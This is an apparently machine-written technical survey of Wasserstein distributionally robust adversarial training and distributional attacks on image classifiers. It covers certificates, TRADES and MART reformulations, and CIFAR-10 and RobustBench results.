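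ReLU networks have no threshold because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L bounds how fast it changes. Take the loss max(0, z) with z₀ = −0.1, γ = 2 and the same cost as before. Both the loss and the penalty are flat at z₀, so gradient ascent stays there and gives a surrogate of 0, while moving to z = 0.4 would give 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Raising γ narrows the range of starting points where this happens but never eliminates it.

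Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve and removes the jump in slope. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defenses, also advises against using ReLUs with this method and says its guarantee holds only for small perturbations.

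### The certificate, term by term

Training gives a low average surrogate on the training set, but the aim is a low loss on distributions near the true one, P. For losses with a fixed upper and lower limit, Sinha and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ }  ≤  γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) + δₙ(t)

for all θ, ρ and γ at once.

- The left side is the largest expected loss under any distribution within transport cost ρ of the true one.
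- γρ is the price multiplied by the adversary's budget.
- The sum is the average surrogate on the training set, which one computes by attacking each example.
- δₙ(t) allows for the difference between the sample and P, including the fact that training chose θ to fit the sample. It shrinks like 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the model and with the confidence required.

This argument avoids the n^(−1/D) rate because, unlike the containment argument for W∞ balls, it doesn't require P to lie in a ball around the sample. The surrogate is a bounded loss, so its average on a sample approaches its expected value in the usual way.

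The first two terms give the tightest bound at ρ = ρ̂, the transport cost of the attacks on the training set, where they add up to the average loss of the attacked examples. In the worked case, this is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. If we keep γ = 2 but change the budget ρ, the bound is still valid but looser. It is 1.25 at ρ = 0.125 and 5 at ρ = 2, while the true worst cases are 1.125 and 4.5.

The certificate bounds an average loss, so a model with a low certified average can still misclassify a particular photograph after a tiny change. The certificate does limit the error rate, because a misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, since the model gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. A certified average of 0.07 therefore means that the error rate is at most about 10% under every distribution in the ball.

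For large networks, δₙ(t) makes the certificate useless as a numerical guarantee. In the version for models with d parameters, δₙ(t) grows like √(d/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 4, before multiplying by unspecified constants. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses and suggest computing the surrogate on test examples instead.

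### A bound on the pointwise adversary

The test version also covers the pointwise adversary. With squared distance as the cost,

average over test examples of max { ℓ(θ; x̃, yᵢ) : d(x̃, xᵢ) ≤ ε }  ≤  γε² + average of φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This holds because a W₂ adversary of the same radius is at least as strong, and every penalty coefficient gives an upper bound on the loss that adversary can cause. The statement has no δₙ because it covers only these test examples.

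The inequality holds for each example before averaging. If γε² plus the surrogate of a single example is below ln 2, no perturbation within ε can make the model misclassify it. This certifies the example's label, but only if the surrogate is computed exactly or bounded from above. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, it underestimates the surrogate, and the certificate may be false. Strong concavity rules out such maxima and limits the underestimate when the ascent stops early.

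### Experiments with small attacks

Sinha and colleagues first tried the method on points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian, labeled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2. They removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes, and about 70% of the remaining points belonged to the inner class. The networks had two hidden layers, of four and two units. They set γ to 2, which made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data when the networks used ELUs.

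A robust boundary should be nearly circular and lie towards the outer edge of the gap, because more examples are at risk of crossing outward than inward. The ELU network trained with the penalty learned such a boundary. Ordinary training, one-step adversarial training with a Euclidean limit, and penalty training with ReLUs all gave lopsided boundaries, though the ReLU boundary from penalty training lay farther out than the other two.

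The MNIST experiment used a convolutional network with ELUs. The average Euclidean length of an image was 9.21, and γ was set to 0.04 times that, or about 0.37. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The competing methods used a radius of √ρ̂, and every method reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under iterated attacks limited by either Euclidean distance or the largest pixel change, all the robust methods made fewer errors than ordinary training, and the penalty method made the fewest.

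The network's gradients near the test images were also much smaller. At the same penalty weight, an adversary moved images less than it did for the other networks, in some cases by orders of magnitude, because moving them raised the loss only slightly.

In both experiments, the certificate stayed above the worst-case loss on test data, and on the synthetic data it was almost tight near ρ̂. But the plotted certificates omit δₙ(t), so they are not guarantees for the true distribution. They are also incomplete because the inner problem is not concave for 2% of MNIST images. The paper suggests checking curvature only at the training images, but this check is approximate because the loss may curve differently along the path of an attack.

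At a larger budget, with γ halved to about 0.18, more than 10% of the images no longer had a concave inner problem, and the methods became harder to tell apart. In another comparison, the competing methods trained against attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel. With a large training budget, the penalty method still did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially those with the pixel limit. This may help explain why iterated adversarial training did better in Staib and Jegelka's comparison, which used the same limit.

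The theory doesn't cover a penalty based on the largest pixel change. Such a penalty stays the same when any pixel other than the most altered one changes, so it adds no downward curvature in that direction. Sinha and colleagues used a heuristic algorithm for this case and saw similar trends.

### Does a high price leave any attack?

The most serious objection is that the theory may need a γ so large that the adversary is harmless. If the loss rises by at most G per unit of distance, the best attack moves no example farther than G/(2γ). With G = 10 and γ = 1,000, every image stays within 0.005 of its original, a hundredth of the usual Euclidean radius for attacks on CIFAR-10. The surrogate is then almost the same as the ordinary loss.

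Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that, for neural networks, any γ low enough for a strong adversary is normally far below the threshold. Even G is NP-hard to compute exactly, and known upper bounds on it reach about a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. L depends on second derivatives and is generally even harder to bound.

The MNIST results weaken this objection somewhat. L is a worst case over all inputs, while the curvature near actual images can be much lower, and a γ of 0.37 made the inner problem concave for 98% of them. But the network was small and had smooth activations, and halving γ made the problem nonconcave for several times as many images. The objection therefore seems right about the guarantee, though the training method can still work as a heuristic, which is how Sinha and colleagues describe it for large budgets.

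Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues accept that the inner problem will have many local maxima and look for better approximate attacks, starting from a property that every optimal attack has.

### Cyclical monotonicity with two points

Suppose two examples with the same label are at 0 and 1, and an attack moves the first to 3 and the second to 2. The total squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. If the examples exchange destinations, so that 0 moves to 2 and 1 moves to 3, the total is 4 + 4 = 8. Both attacks produce the same data and therefore the same loss, but the second has a smaller penalty, so the first can't be optimal.

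An attack is cyclically monotone if no exchange of destinations, among any number of examples, lowers the total squared distance. For two examples x₁ and x₂ with destinations a₁ and a₂, the condition is

(x₁ − x₂) · (a₁ − a₂) ≥ 0

On a line, this means that the attack keeps the examples in order.

Gradient ascent attacks each example separately, so the total squared distance can be larger than necessary to reach the same set of destinations. On a line, small enough steps keep the points in order, which prevents this, but in two dimensions it can happen. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a loss with two peaks, set γ = 3 and start from (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Ascent moves these points to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of about 36.6. Exchanging the destinations would reduce it to 28.0.

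An attack's Monge gap is its average squared distance minus the smallest average squared distance of any plan with the same destinations. The attack falls short of the optimum by at least γ times this gap. An attack with a gap of zero isn't necessarily good, since leaving every example in place also gives a gap of zero.

The exchange argument works only if the two examples have the same label. Suppose the example at 0 is "negative", the one at 1 is "positive", and the decision boundary is at 0.5. The smallest moves that cause two errors take each example just past 0.5, so the examples cross. This violates the two-point condition even though the attack is optimal. When labels are fixed, optimal attacks have to be cyclically monotone only within each class.

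### Two repairs

The first repair, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient ascent on a batch of examples with a reassignment step. This step gives each example the attacked point in the batch with the highest loss minus penalty for that example, and several examples may share a point. Reassignment can move an example from a poor local maximum to a better one reached by another example. A final reassignment makes the attack cyclically monotone on the batch.

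For smooth losses and data with positive density everywhere, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, with a large enough batch, this method comes arbitrarily close to the best attack at any γ. The required batch size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the result has little relevance to images. With a small batch, the method can do worse than plain ascent, because the initial reassignment may move an example away from a good peak.

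The second repair trains another network to carry out the attack. This network computes a convex function ψ of the input, and the attack moves x to the gradient ∇ψ(x). Gradients of convex functions are cyclically monotone. On a line, for example, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the attack can't reverse the order of two points. To keep ψ convex, the network uses positive weights between its layers and convex, increasing activations. Training alternates between improving the attack and improving the classifier.

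### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet-18 classifier. They trained it on clean images for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then for another 50 with each robust method. The penalty methods used γ = 30, while adversarial training and the test attacks used a Euclidean radius of 0.5. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and CIFAR-10.1 is a separately collected set of test images.

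| Training method | Clean | Iterated attack | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Penalty, separate ascent | 90.1% | 52.4% | 48.9% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| Penalty, multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, convex network | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

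The convex network beat adversarial training by more than seven points under AutoAttack, even though that attack is pointwise and uses the same radius as adversarial training. It also took about six times as long to train. None of the robust methods matched ordinary training on CIFAR-10.1, so robustness to attacks didn't carry over to this natural shift. The comparison leaves out the additional regularization that the strongest robust classifiers use.

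Cyclical monotonicity probably doesn't explain much of this improvement. If two images are more than 1 apart and neither moves farther than 0.5, swapping their destinations would move both of them farther. CIFAR-10 images are usually much more than 1 apart. For example, Dai and colleagues found a lower bound of zero at a radius of 2, which means that essentially no two training images from different classes are within 4 of each other. Adversarial training can't move an image farther than 0.5, yet its estimated Monge gap is 0.0008, about the same as for separate ascent. The paper's estimation method gives only an upper bound, so the true gaps may be zero.

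Reassignment should also be rare at these distances. Reassigning an image to an attacked image 3.5 away would incur a penalty of 30 × 3.5², or about 370, far more than the cross-entropy is likely to rise. Multi-start ascent also used 30 steps, compared with 20 for separate ascent, and different step sizes, which may account for its higher accuracy.

Another experiment in the paper varied the rank of a quadratic term in the convex network. The rank limits how many directions the term can move images in. Accuracy under the iterated attack was 47.6% at rank 16 and 58.1% at rank 512. The attack is cyclically monotone at both ranks, but at rank 16 the classifier did worse than with separate ascent. The attack network's capacity matters, and sharing one smooth attack across all images may also help.

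The evidence for cyclical monotonicity is stronger in a control task with two uncertain quantities. A controller must balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps, while the adversary changes the pole's mass and length during training. With a heavier pole than any in training, the controller kept it balanced for an average of 179 steps after ordinary training, 279 with separate ascent, 426 with multi-start ascent and 725 with the convex network. In two dimensions, training samples lie close together and attacks can easily cross. The estimated Monge gap was about 0.02 for separate ascent and roughly a millionth or less for multi-start ascent and the convex network.

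## PGD training, TRADES and MART written as Wasserstein objectives

The penalty method of Sinha and colleagues trains on the loss at the attacked input alone. TRADES and MART, two widely used variants of adversarial training, also use the model's prediction on the clean input, so they don't fit the DRO objective as it stands. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) show in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* how to write both as DRO objectives, and then change the transport cost to get new training methods.

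### What the three methods minimize

Let h(x) be the class probabilities that a network with parameters θ outputs for input x, and let h_y(x) be its probability for the correct class. Cross-entropy is CE(h(x), y) = −log h_y(x). In the formulas below, each maximum is over inputs x̃ within ε of x, and each method minimizes the average over the training set:

PGD training:  max CE(h(x̃), y)

TRADES:  CE(h(x), y) + β max KL(h(x̃), h(x))

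MART:  BCE(h(x), y) + β (1 − h_y(x)) max KL(h(x̃), h(x))

PGD (projected gradient descent) is the usual iterated attack with a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Bui and colleagues usually add the cross-entropy on clean examples to the PGD training objective.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which counts inputs the model classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. The clean loss targets the ordinary error, while the Kullback-Leibler (KL) term targets the boundary error by penalizing predictions that change under attack. The coefficient β sets the balance between the two terms.

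*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) starts from the fact that adversarial examples are defined only for inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean. MART therefore treats misclassified inputs differently, giving the divergence more weight when the clean prediction is poor. Its BCE term is cross-entropy plus −log(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class).

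Two images in a two-class problem show how the methods differ:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class, clean | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of correct class, attacked | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attacked cross-entropy (PGD training) | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Divergence (TRADES) | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Divergence × (1 − clean probability) (MART) | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack changes the prediction more on image A, so A has the larger divergence under TRADES. MART gives more weight to image B because the model already misclassifies it.

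### Why a distribution over single examples is not enough

The DRO objective depends on the distribution Q that the adversary produces, but not on where each piece of mass came from. Suppose two examples with the same label are at 0 and 1, and ε = 1. The TRADES divergence is zero if the adversary leaves both in place, but positive if it swaps them and the model's predictions at 0 and 1 differ. Q is the same in both cases, so no expected loss under Q can equal the TRADES objective. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* also gives TRADES as an example of a loss that standard Wasserstein DRO can't express.

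### Carrying a clean copy

Bui and colleagues solve this by replacing each example (x, y) with the triple (x, x, y). Call the distribution of these triples P_Δ. The adversary may turn a triple into (x̃, x′, y′) at the cost

c = d(x, x̃) if d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, x′ = x and y′ = y; otherwise infinity

The adversary can move the first copy of the input by at most ε but cannot change the second copy or the label. In the swap example, each triple now contains both the attacked input and the clean input it came from, so swapping the inputs and leaving them unchanged give different distributions.

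To recover TRADES, take the loss

g(x̃, x′, y′) = CE(h(x′), y′) + β KL(h(x̃), h(x′))

and let W_c be the lowest average transport cost, as before. The worst case over the ball is then

sup { E_Q[g(x̃, x′, y′)] : W_c(P_Δ, Q) ≤ ε }

= sup { E[g(x̃, x, y)] : no move is longer than ε }

= E_P[ max { g(x̃, x, y) : d(x̃, x) ≤ ε } ]

= E_P[ max { CE(h(x), y) + β KL(h(x̃), h(x)) : d(x̃, x) ≤ ε } ]

= E_P[ CE(h(x), y) + β max { KL(h(x̃), h(x)) : d(x̃, x) ≤ ε } ]

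The first equality holds because a plan with finite cost can't change the clean copy or the label, and can't move the first copy farther than ε. The average cost of such a plan is at most ε, so the shared budget never restricts the adversary. The adversary can therefore choose the worst x̃ for each example separately, which gives the second equality. The third substitutes the definition of g, and the last moves the clean loss outside the maximum because that loss doesn't depend on x̃. Minimizing over θ gives TRADES.

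The other methods differ only in g. PGD training with a clean term uses g = CE(h(x′), y′) + β CE(h(x̃), y′), and MART uses g = BCE(h(x′), y′) + β(1 − h_{y′}(x′)) KL(h(x̃), h(x′)). Bui and colleagues extend the duality theorem to infinite costs, then use it to prove the result. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) simplifies the construction by assigning zero transport cost to every move within ε.

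MART matches its Wasserstein form less closely than TRADES does. Bui and colleagues note that the original MART chooses x̃ to maximize cross-entropy, whereas their version maximizes the divergence. DRO requires the objective to be the worst case of a single loss, but the original MART minimizes one loss and chooses x̃ to maximize another. Birrell and Ebrahimi also write MART differently, with BCE at the attacked input.

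### Replacing the wall with a slope

An infinite cost beyond ε only reproduces the original methods. Bui and colleagues get new ones by making the cost finite:

ĉ(x, x̃) = d(x, x̃) if d(x, x̃) < ε, and ε + (d(x, x̃) − ε)/τ otherwise

A small τ makes the slope beyond ε steep, and the infinite wall returns as τ goes to 0. On CIFAR-10 they use ε = 8/255 and τ = 4/255. Moving an image by 8/255 then costs 0.031, while moving it by 10/255 costs 0.531, about 17 times as much. The new objective is

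minimize over θ and γ ≥ 0:  γε + (1/n) Σᵢ max over x̃ of { g(x̃, xᵢ, yᵢ) − γ ĉ(xᵢ, x̃) }

Sinha and colleagues fix the price γ, whereas this method learns it during training. The budget now matters, because an adversary can save on some images to push others past ε. Each training step does the following:

1. Draw a batch and start each attack at a random point within ε of the clean image.
2. Repeatedly shift every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises g, then pull the image back towards the original by an amount proportional to γ.
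3. Lower γ if the batch's average transport cost is below ε, and raise it if the cost is above ε.
4. Update θ on the attacked and clean images.

The algorithm doesn't exactly follow the gradient of this objective. The gradient of the cost can be hundreds of times larger than the gradient of the loss, so a combined step would keep the attack close to the clean image. Bui and colleagues therefore separate the outward and inward steps and use only the sign of the loss gradient. On CIFAR-10, they also use Euclidean distance for the inward step but the largest pixel change for updating γ.

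### The gains reported in 2022

Bui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with each method, once with the hard limit and once with the graded cost. Test attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01, about a third as much, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The PGD attack took 200 steps and was run on all 10,000 test images, while AutoAttack was run on 1,000. Each cell shows percent accuracy with the hard limit, then with the graded cost.

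| Data and test | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 86.4 → 86.4 | 80.8 → 84.4 | 81.9 → 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 46.0 → 48.9 | 51.9 → 53.6 | 53.3 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 42.5 → 44.8 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 48.2 → 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 72.4 → 73.5 | 68.1 → 69.6 | 68.1 → 67.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 41.7 → 45.1 | 49.7 → 49.9 | 49.8 → 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 39.3 → 41.9 | 46.7 → 47.8 | 44.8 → 48.5 |

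Accuracy under attack rose in every comparison, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. Some of the AutoAttack gains are small for a sample of 1,000 images, where 0.8 points is eight images. With training and testing on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 instead, the gains under PGD were 3.7 points for PGD training, 0.5 for TRADES and 0.3 for MART.

They also trained a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 and ran AutoAttack on the full test set. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 53.0% for PGD training, from 53.8% to 54.5% for TRADES, and from 53.9% to 54.4% for a method that also perturbs the network's weights. The results were competitive at the time, though the RobustBench leaderboard already listed a TRADES version of the weight-perturbation method at 56.2%.

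### Where the gains come from

Rewriting the objectives does not change the trained model, so any real gain must come from the graded cost or from how the researchers tuned and ran the training. The effect of τ suggests that the graded cost is responsible. Bui and colleagues found that very small values, which nearly restore the hard limit on perturbations, hardly improved robustness, while very large values reduced clean accuracy, to 68.7% at τ = 1.

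But a graded cost also lets the attack go farther, and training against a larger attack usually makes a network more robust. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the average largest pixel change was 0.034, compared with 0.031 for the hard limit, and 78% of pixels had moved slightly more than ε. Bui and colleagues therefore also ran PGD training with larger hard limits:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
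|---|---|
| Hard limit of 0.031 | 46.0% |
| Hard limit of 0.034 | 46.7% |
| Hard limit of 0.037 | 44.9% |
| Graded cost, ε = 0.031 | 48.9% |

On these numbers, the larger radius accounts for only 0.7 of the 2.9 points. But the drop at 0.037 is odd and suggests that single runs can vary by a point or more.

Liu and colleagues reran the comparison for PGD training with three random seeds per method, and their results favor the radius explanation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii and attacked them at 8/255 after the last epoch:

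| Training radius | Hard limit: clean | Hard limit: AutoAttack | Graded cost: clean | Graded cost: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 42.8% |
| 10/255 | 82.3% | 43.2% | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| 12/255 | 79.6% | 44.5% | 78.7% | 45.5% |

At each radius, the graded cost gains about a point under AutoAttack and loses almost a point on clean images. A hard limit of 10/255 does slightly better under attack than the graded cost at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. Interpolating between the results of the hard-limit networks at 8/255 and 10/255 gives about 42.2% under AutoAttack at a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The graded cost reaches 42.8%, so about half of its 1.2-point gain remains after allowing for the loss of clean accuracy. This remaining gain is not much larger than the variation between seeds.

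The gain also depends on when training stops. Under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255, the graded cost raised last-epoch accuracy from 45.2% to 46.6%, but best-epoch accuracy only from 52.9% to 53.2%. At the other radii Liu and colleagues tried, the best-epoch gain was between 0.4 and 0.9 points. CIFAR-100 showed no gain at the best epoch, and for TRADES on CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.1 points at either epoch. The graded cost seems to reduce robust overfitting a little in PGD training, but early stopping reduces it much more.

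Training settings can matter more than either change. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that PGD training with early stopping can match almost all improvements proposed before 2020, including TRADES. It also finds that earlier papers differed in weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) and in normalization settings during attacks. Bui and colleagues used seven times as much weight decay for their ResNet-18 networks as Liu and colleagues did, which may explain some of the disagreement.

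Birrell and Ebrahimi, whose own method adds reweighting to transport, ran the published code for the graded version of PGD training on CIFAR-10. They got 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.7% clean accuracy, compared with 44.8% and 86.4% in the original paper. The 3.6-point difference in AutoAttack accuracy between the two runs is larger than the original paper's 2.3-point gain over ordinary PGD training. Birrell and Ebrahimi's table compares the new run with the original paper's 42.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the apparent gain of 5.9 points mixes the effect of the method with differences between runs.

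### Is the budget really shared?

Bui and colleagues attribute the improvement to the learned multiplier, which depends on the whole dataset and so links the attack on one image to the attacks on others. Their measurements make this doubtful. The graded cost is about 0.2 at the average pixel change of 0.034, and because the cost is convex, the average cost is at least that high. This is about six times the budget of 0.031, so the final attacks are outside the Wasserstein ball in the stated objective.

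The update rule should then raise γ, but the paper reports that γ tends to fall to 0 during training. At γ = 0, there is no penalty for moving the images, and ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by 20/255, two and a half times the radius. Yet every pixel stayed within 1.1ε. The algorithm as described seems unlikely to produce both results.

The MNIST experiments have a similar problem. After training at a pixel limit of 0.3, TRADES had an accuracy of 0.6% under a PGD attack of 0.4, while the graded version had 94.5%. The inward step followed the gradient of the largest pixel change, which affects only one pixel at a time. In 40 steps, it could pull back at most 40 of an image's 784 pixels, while the outward steps could move the others by as much as 0.7. The graded version was therefore probably trained against attacks much larger than 0.3. The right comparison would be TRADES with a larger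 hard limit, but the larger-radius controls in the paper used CIFAR-10.

A transport cost that grows gradually with distance isn't always better than a hard limit on perturbations. Bui and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with the fixed-penalty method of Sinha and colleagues, which reached 86.7% clean accuracy and 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary PGD training scored ten points higher under AutoAttack at about the same clean accuracy. The method's squared Euclidean cost doesn't match an attack that limits the change to each pixel, so the choice of distance may matter more here than whether the limit is soft.

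Isolating the effect of sharing the budget would require comparing a learned penalty weight with a fixed one, using the same graded transport cost and attacks of the same average size. The evaluation also lacks a test attack with a shared budget, as does Staib and Jegelka's comparison. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) extends TRADES to attacks with a shared budget.

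## Testing trained networks against distributional attacks

A W₂ attacker is at least as strong as a pointwise attacker of the same radius, but this theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a real network loses. Until 2023, even researchers who trained networks with Wasserstein DRO tested them only against pointwise attacks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) noticed this gap and used an analysis of small radii to build a test attack with a budget shared across examples.

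### How fast the worst loss rises

Like Staib and Jegelka's joint attack, the analysis treats the loss as linear near each example. Let aᵢ again be its steepest slope at example i, which is the dual norm of the loss's gradient in the input, and let tᵢ be the distance that example i moves. The attacker maximizes the average of aᵢtᵢ while keeping the average of tᵢ^p within ε^p. Hölder's inequality gives the answer for p above 1:

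worst-case loss = ordinary loss + εΥ + o(ε), where Υ = ((1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1

The term o(ε) becomes negligible compared with ε as the radius shrinks. In this notation, the division of the budget given earlier is

tᵢ = ε (aᵢ/Υ)^(q−1)

Υ is the average slope for a pointwise attacker (q = 1) and the root mean square of the slopes for a W₂ attacker (q = 2). With slopes of 1 and 4, the loss rises at a rate of 2.5 under the pointwise attack and 2.92 under the W₂ attack. The difference is larger when most slopes are close to zero. If only one example in ten has a nonzero slope, the W₂ attacker raises the loss 3.2 times as fast as the pointwise attacker.

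Bai and colleagues need only a bound on the slope of the loss, whereas the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues needs a bound on how fast the slope changes. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) prove that an attacker who moves each example as a whole, without splitting it between destinations, does as well as the full Wasserstein adversary, up to o(ε). They apply the same kind of attack to networks that choose trades to offset the risk of a financial contract, with price paths in place of images. They find that small shifts in the distribution of paths badly degrade the performance of networks trained in the ordinary way.

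### The gradient attack

The attack on image classifiers repeats the small-radius solution in small steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at every image, and its norm.
2. Combine the norms into Υ.
3. Move each image a short way in its steepest direction, by a distance proportional to (aᵢ/Υ)^(q−1).
4. If the images together have moved farther than the budget allows, shrink all the displacements by the same factor.
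5. Return any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 to that range, and repeat.

With p = ∞ and a limit on each pixel, this is the ordinary PGD attack, or the fast gradient sign method if there is only one step. Strictly, step 4 should use the matching between original and altered images that gives the smallest distance. Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own altered version because computing that matching takes too long. The W₂ distance is never larger than the distance measured this way, so the attack stays within the ball.

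The attack loss matters a great deal, because an attacker who follows the gradient of cross-entropy wastes some of the shared budget on images that the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues instead modify the difference of logits ratio (DLR), one of the losses in AutoAttack. For a correctly classified image, DLR is minus the gap between the two highest logits (the raw scores that the network gives each class), divided by the gap between the highest and the third highest. Their rectified version, ReDLR, is the same for correctly classified images but zero for misclassified ones, so these have no gradient and use no further budget.

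### Results on RobustBench

RobustBench supplies trained networks along with their accuracy under pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues averaged the results of its leading CIFAR-10 networks, with a radius of 8/255 for the largest pixel change and 0.5 for Euclidean distance:

| Attack | Largest pixel change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| W₂ with cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
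| W₂ with DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| W₂ with ReDLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

The best W₂ attack lowers accuracy by another 12 to 14 points. Three of the four figures in the middle rows are higher than AutoAttack's, which is impossible for an optimal W₂ attack, so those attacks must have missed many errors. Anyone who tested only with cross-entropy could have concluded that sharing the budget makes little difference.

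Networks with similar pointwise accuracy can differ widely under the W₂ attack. The table lists five such networks by their RobustBench names, at a pixel radius of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Pointwise | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better (larger version) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 55.2% |
| Gowal2021Improving (larger version) | 88.7% | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| Zhang2019Theoretically (TRADES) | 84.9% | 53.1% | 40.1% |
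| Chen2020Adversarial | 86.0% | 51.6% | 29.7% |
| Wong2020Fast | 83.3% | 43.2% | 37.0% |

Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

These W₂ figures are probably too high. The TRADES network loses 6.0 points of accuracy at a pointwise radius of 2/255, another 7.8 points by 4/255 and another 18.1 by 8/255. Causing all of these errors takes only about a fifth of the W₂ budget, even if every image has to move the full distance for its group. The rest could move another 20% of the images by 16/255 each. If that many more images can be misclassified within that distance, which seems likely, the true W₂ accuracy is at most about 33% rather than 40%.

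Bai and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. They first used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, to find such a change for each image. The root mean square size of these changes is a W₂ radius at which all 1,000 images can be misclassified. At that radius, their own attack caused 934 errors, even though the radius was only 0.0007, where the linear approximation should be most accurate.

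They also derive an estimate of accuracy that needs no repeated attack. Suppose misclassified images have an average loss of W and correctly classified ones an average loss of C. Each new error raises the loss by about W − C, so an attacker who can raise the average loss by εΥ can lower accuracy by at most about εΥ/(W − C). For a batch of 100 images on a ResNet-18, the estimate takes half a second, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. For the TRADES network at a W₂ radius of 1/255, the method predicts that between 85.6% and 98.4% of the clean accuracy survives, and 95.7% survives the 50-step attack.

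This lower bound on accuracy is not a certificate. Its derivation assumes that few images are so close to the decision boundary that they can become misclassified with almost no rise in loss. The bound also holds only as the radius goes to zero. At a pointwise radius of 8/255, it was above the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks.

### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) test whether a little extra training can fix the weakness. They take networks already robust to pointwise attacks and train them for up to 20 more epochs with a version of TRADES that confines the attacker to a W₂ ball instead of a W∞ ball.

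The difficulty is again that Υ depends on the whole training set, and it changes whenever the network does. Each training step therefore begins with an estimate:

1. Compute Υ on a random 10% of the training images.
2. Draw a batch, compute the same quantity Υ_B for the batch alone, and give the batch a radius of εΥ_B/Υ.
3. Attack the batch with 20 steps of the gradient attack, using ReDLR.
4. Update the network using cross-entropy on the clean labels plus six times the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked predictions.

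Batches with steeper losses get larger budgets. If the network stayed fixed, the batch budgets would add up to the budget for the full dataset. Staib and Jegelka's method stores a budget for every example, whereas this method recomputes the budgets from current gradients. The attack and the update use different losses because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for learning from them. Like the original MART, the procedure therefore does not minimize a single worst-case loss.

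The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning, at a radius of 8/255. The test attacks took 20 steps, so the pointwise figures are higher than those from AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean | Pointwise | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 (TRADES) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee 2024 | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal 2020 | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
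| Cui 2023 | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| Wang 2023 (smaller version) | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

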